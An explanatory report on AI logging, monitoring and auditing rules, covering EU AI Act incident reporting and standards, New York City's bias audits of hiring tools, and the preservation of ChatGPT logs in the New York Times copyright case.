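Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Privacy law can limit that period, and a similar conflict between retention and privacy arose over ChatGPT's logs in the New York Times case. The provider will usually hold the logs if it hosts the system, while the deployer will hold them if the system runs on its own computers. It makes sense for their contract to specify in advance who holds the logs.

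Six months is short for some problems in this field. Khilar's best possible test needed about 46 weeks to detect a faint extraction campaign, and a borrower may take more than a year to default. An operator that learns of a backdoor's trigger can search only the requests it still has. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would struggle to argue that this period suited the system's purpose. The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale.

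### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply the data. The provider must describe the arrangements in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority.

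Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only for serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) pointed out in draft guidance that the Act doesn't define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one. The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
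| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. In the 15-day cases, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

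It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps auditors, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance says that the deployer takes over the reporting duty if the provider doesn't respond within 24 hours.

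### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

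Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an old system without significant design changes. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission's online answers still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the Omnibus has replaced that date.

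### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of digital laws gives an earlier date for monitoring and incident reports. Its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in most of the regulated products.

The claim has a basis in the text. The original Act postponed the rule that classifies such products as high-risk, and all "corresponding obligations", until 2 August 2027, the date Digital Policy Alert gave in an older entry. The Omnibus replaced that clause with one that postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition, *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*, shows that Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.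 On this reading, the Omnibus brought these two duties forward by a year while it delayed the rest.

However, both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The exemption for older systems leads to the same result. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every regulated product on sale in December 2026 is such an older system. The only exceptions to the exemption are the Act's list of banned practices, which still applies, and the rule for public authorities and some large EU databases.

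Articles 72 and 73 have therefore formally applied since August 2026, but they don't yet seem to bind any provider. This isn't explicit in the Omnibus, but other parts of it fit this reading. For machinery, which now has its own regime, the European Union wants rules equivalent to Articles 72 and 73 to apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to match the other high-risk rules. In its online answers, the Commission also gives only the 2027 and 2028 dates for high-risk obligations.

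The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus also removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. Each provider still needs a plan. The lawmakers wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation, but the change will make plans harder to compare.

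### ETSI's standard and its British origin

Until those dates, a company that wants to follow a published rule on AI logs can use EN 304 223, a European standard from ETSI. In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for the cyber security of AI, and took it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification in April and adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025.

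National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies do not have to follow it unless a contract or another law requires it.

Principle 12 concerns monitoring. System operators, who roughly correspond to deployers in the AI Act, "shall" log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigations and vulnerability repair. They "should" analyse those logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, such as that caused by drift or data poisoning. They also "should" monitor their models' performance over time.

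In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard therefore requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they review them.

The difference is understandable. The standard covers everyone from a large AI company to a small firm that adds a bought-in chatbot to its website, and the small firm may have nobody who can analyse the logs. An assessor can also check within minutes whether logs exist, but judging the analysis would require a baseline, a threshold and an acceptable false-alarm rate, none of which the standard defines.

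Some of its other provisions on attacks are binding. Developers that offer an API have to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits, which make it harder to reverse engineer the model. Developers and operators also have to create, test and maintain a plan for AI incidents, though an operator that never looks at its logs may not notice one.

A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. The standard doesn't require an outside certifier and only recommends independent security testers, so a company could assess itself and announce that it conforms. A customer that relies on the announcement should ask who did the assessment and which recommendations the company followed.

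### ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard for AI logs

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed standard on logging alone. ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, describes typical log entries with a time, a source, a type of event, the recorded data and a level of severity. It groups the triggers for logging into three categories:

- Events in operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests with their outcomes.
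- Automated monitoring may detect an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, drift, or inputs outside the area for which the developer designed the system.
- Human oversight covers events such as a person stepping in to change a decision.

An automated trigger is only as reliable as its detector. If the threshold for drift is too high, the log will contain no drift events, and a reader may mistake this for stability. Ordinary requests and outcomes may therefore be the most valuable entries, because an auditor can use them to recalculate the statistics with a different threshold. They also show how many normal cases there were, which a log of alarms alone would not.

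The draft makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log, and requires the provider's documentation to justify the choice. The documentation must also recommend how often to monitor and explain what the system does if the log runs out of memory. The memory requirement matters because an attacker could flood the log with harmless events before doing anything suspicious.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so the recommended frequency could become binding. If those instructions call for a monthly check, a deployer that never runs one would normally break the law even if it kept every log.

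ISO/IEC put the draft to an international vote that closed on 10 February 2026, and the catalogue entry listed a forecast publication date of 14 June 2027. That date would leave providers less than six months to adapt their systems before the Annex III rules start. The text may still change.

### Which standards give a presumption of conformity

If a system follows a harmonised standard, authorities have to presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. This makes such standards attractive to companies, since the Act uses vague terms such as "appropriate".

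A European standard becomes harmonised in this sense only if the Commission requested it and has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The key standards for high-risk AI were still missing in July 2026, and the law firm Cooley describes this as the main reason for postponing the Annex III rules.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It notes that the developers and operators it covers can be providers and deployers under the Act, but it lacks the annex in which ETSI's harmonised standards normally match their clauses to legal requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 may eventually give a presumption. European standards bodies are preparing it in response to the Commission's requests for AI Act standards, but it must first pass its votes and appear in the Official Journal.

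The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, provides one way to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. A high-risk system is treated as complying if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The Omnibus repeats this existing rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new rule in the Omnibus that requires the Commission to request standards covering both the AI Act and the product-safety laws.

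A harmonised standard on logging would support a claim that the system can record the right events, as Article 12 requires, but would not show that anyone analysed them, because that duty falls under Article 72.

### A credit-scoring system from log to authority

Suppose a software company starts selling a credit-scoring system in January 2028 and a bank uses it for 8,000 loan applications a month. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so the company has the provider's duties and the bank has the deployer's. The figures are invented. These are four entries from the log:

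| Time | Source | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May, 02:00 | Data import | Format change | The data supplier's file format 7 replaces format 6 |
| 12 May, 10:14 | Scoring model 4.2 | Score | Application 3107, monthly income €0, default risk 31%, refusal recommended |
| 12 May, 10:31 | Loan officer 17 | Human decision | Refusal confirmed |
| 1 June, 08:00 | Monthly check | Alarm | Refusal rate 22.25%, limit 21.8% |

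Over the previous two years, the bank refused 20% of applications on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points from month to month. It set its alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 21.8%. In May it refused 1,780 of the 8,000 applications.

The bank splits the applications by type of income. It refused 65% of the 400 applicants receiving maternity benefit, but only the usual 20% of the 7,600 with other kinds of income. The log shows an income of zero for the 300 maternity benefit recipients who applied after the format change. The system had misread the new file and refused 80% of them, instead of the usual 20%.

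The bank has to consider tampering before it blames the file. The hashes of the model's files match the approved version, so the bank then sends the 300 applications to a trusted copy of the model. With an income of zero, the copy gives the same scores as before, and with the correct income it refuses about 20%. The model itself has not changed. If somebody had poisoned the data for a recent retraining, the current version would have scored the correct inputs differently from the previous one.

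The investigation depends on the log containing the inputs. If the system had recorded only scores and decisions, the bank would have seen the extra refusals but not the zero incomes.

The monthly check can also miss faults that affect few applicants. If the error had affected only 60 applicants, it would have caused about 36 extra refusals and raised the overall refusal rate to 20.45%, too little to trigger an alarm. A separate check on applicants receiving maternity benefit would have caught it easily. But a bank that checks 50 groups every month will get more false alarms unless it tightens the thresholds, as with repeated weekly tests. The bank should also compare results for men and women, using statistics like those in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools.

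EU equality law bans treating women less favourably in access to services because of maternity, so the refusals may count as a serious incident. If the bank realises this on 2 June, it must tell the software company immediately, then the authority, and stop using the system if the fault still puts applicants at risk. The software company must then report by 17 June at the latest. Neither should overwrite the faulty import software without first telling the authority.

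The authority in this case would normally be the national financial supervisor. It could ask for these documents:

| Document | Who keeps it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, with the monitoring plan | Software company | What the company promised to monitor, and how |
| Instructions for use | Both | How to read the log and how often to check it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Bank | Whether the bank had considered such a risk before it used the system |
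| Log for May, with the record of the format change | Bank | Every affected application and the time at which the fault began |
| Monthly check reports | Bank | The baseline, the threshold, the result and who reviewed it |
| Results from the trusted copy | Bank or software company | That the input caused the refusals |
| Incident report and corrective action | Software company | When each company knew, and what it did for the 300 applicants |

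These records would be good evidence of what happened to the applicants in the log. They wouldn't prove that the log is complete, so the supervisor should compare it with the bank's separate loan files. An application that appears in the files but not in the log would be a reason to doubt the rest of the log.

### Logs that nobody reads

A company can satisfy the logging rules in Principle 12 of ETSI's standard without anyone looking at the logs. This is less true of the AI Act, which requires providers to analyse performance data and deployers to monitor their systems. A provider that only stored its logs would breach Article 72.

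But a provider could meet the wording of Article 72 with very little analysis. The Act doesn't set a frequency, a statistic or a minimum power, so a monitoring plan might only require checking the average refusal rate once a year. In the example, if the bank had corrected the fault at the end of May, the annual rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody would have noticed. Under a special rule, banks fulfil their monitoring duty by complying with financial law on internal governance, which may be demanding but wasn't written to detect poisoned models.

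The reporting deadlines give a careless company a small advantage because they start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. A company that rarely looks for incidents will become aware of them later, if at all. Possible fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the main duties discourage this carelessness, but an authority has to discover a breach before it can fine the company.

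Unread logs still have some value. If the bank had run no checks and an applicant had complained in July, the bank could have used the logs to find the zero income within hours and identify the other 299 people. But if it kept logs only for the minimum retention period, it could have begun deleting the affected entries on 9 November, and a complaint in December might have come too late.

ETSI therefore seems right to require logs even from companies that can't analyse them well, but accepting the logs as evidence of monitoring seems wrong. A supervisor could test the monitoring by changing 60 incomes to zero in an old log and running the bank's monthly check on the altered log. If the check raises no alarm, the bank's signed reports are poor evidence that its system was working properly.

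## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City specifies which statistic auditors of hiring tools must calculate, whereas the EU's AI Act classes these tools as high-risk but doesn't say which statistic their providers should monitor. Under New York's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how often it favours candidates of each sex and race, and the employer has published a summary. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

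These are output audits with an unusual baseline. The auditor compares each group's results with those of the most successful group rather than with the tool's earlier behaviour.

### Which tools the law covers

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give candidates a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's final rule interprets this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

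- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One interviews everyone who scores above 80, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30%, a written test at 30% and a manager's opinion at 40%, so it doesn't need one. If the second employer raised the score's weight to 40% and lowered the weight of the manager's opinion to 30%, it would need an audit too.

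The audit requirement applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city and the tool assesses people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. An employer that uses AI only to search a database for people to invite to apply needs no audit. At least ten business days before using a covered tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

### Who does the audit, and with what data

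Anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool can't audit it. During the audit, the auditor can't work for, or have a significant financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The city doesn't license or approve auditors. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure that one took place.

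These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still depends on fees from a client who would prefer good results. The auditor also has many choices to make. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Normally, the audit has to use historical data from real candidates. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. The department hasn't defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain the source. Auditors aren't allowed to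 guess candidates' race or sex from their names or other information.

The summary must include the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score for the audit, so it allows an employer to publish very low impact ratios and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

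### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

If a tool selects or classifies candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who move forward or receive a given classification. The impact ratio compares the groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

For example, suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women.

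| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it isn't the legal definition of discrimination. An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 may be able to justify its criteria by the needs of the job, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that an employer will win a lawsuit. Local Law 144 requires calculating the ratio but doesn't mention the 0.8 threshold.

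The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a disadvantage that the broader categories hide. For instance, if a tool favours white men and black women equally over everyone else, the ratios for sex alone and race alone may show little disparity.

Some tools score candidates without selecting anybody. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of all candidates, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. This ratio can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if only the 20 highest scorers get interviews, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

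### Small numbers

In the example with 700 applicants, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool treated men and women alike, a difference of ten percentage points or more would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

The rates and the ratio would be the same with a tenth as many applicants (12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women selected), but they would be much weaker evidence of bias. If a tool selected each applicant with a probability of 25%, regardless of sex, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would be below 0.8 about 58% of the time with groups this small, and about 9% of the time with 400 men and 300 women.

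The city's rule includes an invented example of a complete audit, in which the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. Seven of the 17 women were selected, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets the auditor leave this group out because it falls below the 2% limit. Leaving it out avoids reporting a meaningless number, but the audit then doesn't check how the tool treats Native American women.

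Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate makes the problem worse, because that group may rank first by chance. Suppose there are 14 combinations of sex and race with 50 applicants each, and the tool selects every applicant with the same 25% probability. The highest group selection rate will typically be about 35% and the lowest about 15%, a ratio of roughly 0.4 without any bias.

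In large samples, by contrast, a ratio close to 1 can still reflect a real difference. If a tool selects 30% of 50,000 men and 28.5% of 50,000 women, the ratio is 0.95, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. An audit would be more informative if it gave a margin of error with each ratio, which the law doesn't require.

### How pooling hides an employer

Pooling employers' data gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide one employer's results. This could happen if the employer in the first example shared an audit with a much larger one that uses the same tool.

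| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Small | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 1,020 of 3,400 (30%) | 960 of 3,300 (29%) | 0.97 |

The small employer is allowed to publish the 0.97 because it contributed its data. The tool may produce different results for the two employers because they hire for different jobs or set different passing scores.

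Pooling can also make fair employers look biased. If one employer selects half of its 800 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 200 male applicants and a tenth of its 800 female applicants, each has a ratio of 1.0. Together, they select 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.43.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and one type of job, and 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

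Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. This conflicts less than it seems to with the later result, which is a count of audits rather than ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 9 in every 386 ratios were below 0.8 and these low ratios were spread at random, about 42% of full audits would have at least one.

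Many published ratios leave out a lot of candidates. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, there were far more of these applicants than of those the auditor could count. To measure how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if all x unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

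If the first example also had 100 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 15% (60 of 400) to 40% (160 of 400). With the men's rate still at 30%, the women's rate could be anywhere from half the men's to a third higher. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, but that is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

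An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 25 of the 100, the women's rate would have to be between 16% and 26%. The law doesn't require auditors to report this figure, but they could easily do so.

Test data caused worse problems, though only 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which should produce similar rates for all groups if there are enough applicants, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. These audits had little or no chance of finding bias.

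Pooled data made it hard to tell whose results a report described. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to share some underlying results. This may be legal, but a candidate who reads Pfizer's report can't tell how the tool treated Pfizer's applicants.

In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, although none should, since every group is compared with the most selected one. The law requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it.

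Comparing one year with the next was also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address. Few reports identified the tool's version, so a change in the ratios could come from a new model, different applicants or different data. Without the version, readers also can't be sure that the audited tool is the one in use.

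### How many employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

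This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and they don't have to publish that decision or register it with the city. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The table gives six possible explanations for a missing audit, adapted from their list.

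| Why no audit was found | Violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but gives the output too little weight to be covered | No |
| It uses a covered tool and doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It had an audit done but decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It published the audit where the students couldn't find it | Possibly, since the summary must be easy to find |

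Only 26 of the employers the researchers contacted completed the survey, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several companies put their audits aside after the final rule of April 2023 because they believed people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they were right.

The sample was also unrepresentative. It consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

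There is good reason to suspect that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

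A company's lawyers might advise it to risk a fine rather than publish an audit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit that costs the company far more.

### The State Comptroller's review

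In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

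Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give the same numbers and report that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, would benefit from stricter enforcement because it sells such audits, and it produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected.

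The 17 are possible violations, and some of the 32 companies may have had more than one. The department had taken the companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the review did not measure how many employers use a covered tool without publishing anything, which is probably the more serious offence.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. But candidates rarely know whether a tool ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its output. And when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

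The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to look for possible violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate every possible violation the Comptroller had found.

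### Enforcement and law in 2026

The department's attitude may have changed since then. Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner early in 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm to its clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More staff would help, but investigators would also need to examine an employer's hiring process from the inside to determine whether a tool is covered.

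The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

Federal policy has moved against enforcement based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June argued that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The four-fifths rule is a guideline for detecting disparate impact. If federal agencies stop pursuing these cases, employers may be less afraid to publish a low ratio, but they will have less reason to correct it. State and city law would still apply.

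### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Before Local Law 144, outsiders had almost no figures on how these tools treated applicants. Researchers now have a collection of 116 audits, and the Comptroller used published reports to show how little the city's own check had found. Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be inside companies, which have to record their results, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also avoided them, even though the city hadn't penalised anyone. Avoiding the tools could reduce discrimination by software but might not reduce discrimination overall, because nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters.

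Critics reply that an audit can make a tool look better tested than it is. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

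Even a correctly calculated ratio covers only part of what most people mean by bias. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability discrimination. In City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a commenter on the draft rule objected that an audit based only on impact ratios equates bias with differences between groups. A tool that picked candidates at random would do well on such an audit if there were enough applicants, but it would be useless for hiring. Conversely, a group may have a lower rate because fewer of its applicants hold a licence that the job legally requires.

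The critics seem right about claims such as "passed", but that is a reason to improve the audits rather than abolish them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of all audits, a ban on overwriting old ones, and ratios calculated at the passing scores employers actually use. Wright and colleagues would also define a covered tool by its purpose, so that an employer couldn't avoid the law by describing its hiring process differently. This change would probably help the most, because the others affect only employers that already publish an audit.

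## ChatGPT logs as evidence in the New York Times case

In a lawsuit, a judge can decide which of a company's records outsiders see, whereas employers in New York City largely make that decision themselves for their audit results. In the copyright dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the court ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations from its inference log.

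The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Other newspapers and several authors brought similar cases, which a federal court in Manhattan has combined. The publishers claim that OpenAI illegally copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT's answers reproduce or replace those articles. OpenAI's defense is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Whether a use is fair depends partly on whether it transforms the original work and whether it harms the market for that work.

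The logs matter most for the claim about answers, which the Times had supported with an exhibit of prompts that made the model reproduce its articles. Like NewsGuard's malign prompts, these show what a chatbot can be made to do, but not how often it does so for ordinary users. In a June 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) complained that one plaintiff had threatened in its prompts to murder a kitten unless the model completed news articles word for word. The Times's side had conceded that its exhibit didn't reflect how the average person uses ChatGPT.

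### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI stores consumers' chats until users delete them, and promises to purge deleted chats within 30 days. In January 2025, the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to stop these deletions. She refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could set the chats aside or anonymise them. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so voluntarily, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that a significant number of chats had been deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, therefore directed the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

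The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete the chat afterwards. OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this, that it already kept tens of billions of chats they could sample, and that complying would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users.

If the publishers were right, article text would appear less often in the remaining chats than in all chats. Suppose users delete 10% of their chats, and article text appears in one of every 100,000 chats they keep and five of every 100,000 they delete. The rate across all chats is then 1.4 per 100,000, so an estimate from the kept chats alone would be 29% too low.

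Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang, upheld her order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. That inference seems enough to justify a temporary order, since nobody could test it once the chats were gone, but it isn't evidence that users actually do this. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang had also stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public.

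The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under a compromise that the court approved in October. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) notes that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. This is limited data from April to September 2025, and it excludes conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It probably starts in April because chats deleted up to 30 days before the order still existed.

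OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and that it had no effect on business customers with a zero-retention contract, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers and so had nothing to preserve. Such a contract protects confidential data very well, but it also removes the evidence an output audit would need. A customer that has to keep logs for six months under European law would have to store them itself.

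### How large a sample

OpenAI compresses old chats, and only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. It would have to decompress all of its old chats to find every one that mentions the Times. The two sides therefore agreed to study a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion chats in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

They had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works. The table applies the lower figure to each sample size. Because relevant chats are so rare, the relative 95% margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number expected in the sample.

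| Sample | Relevant chats expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |

The smallest sample is precise enough to show whether such chats are common or rare. The largest would have exposed 70 times as many conversations, and it is not clear that either side needed the extra precision.

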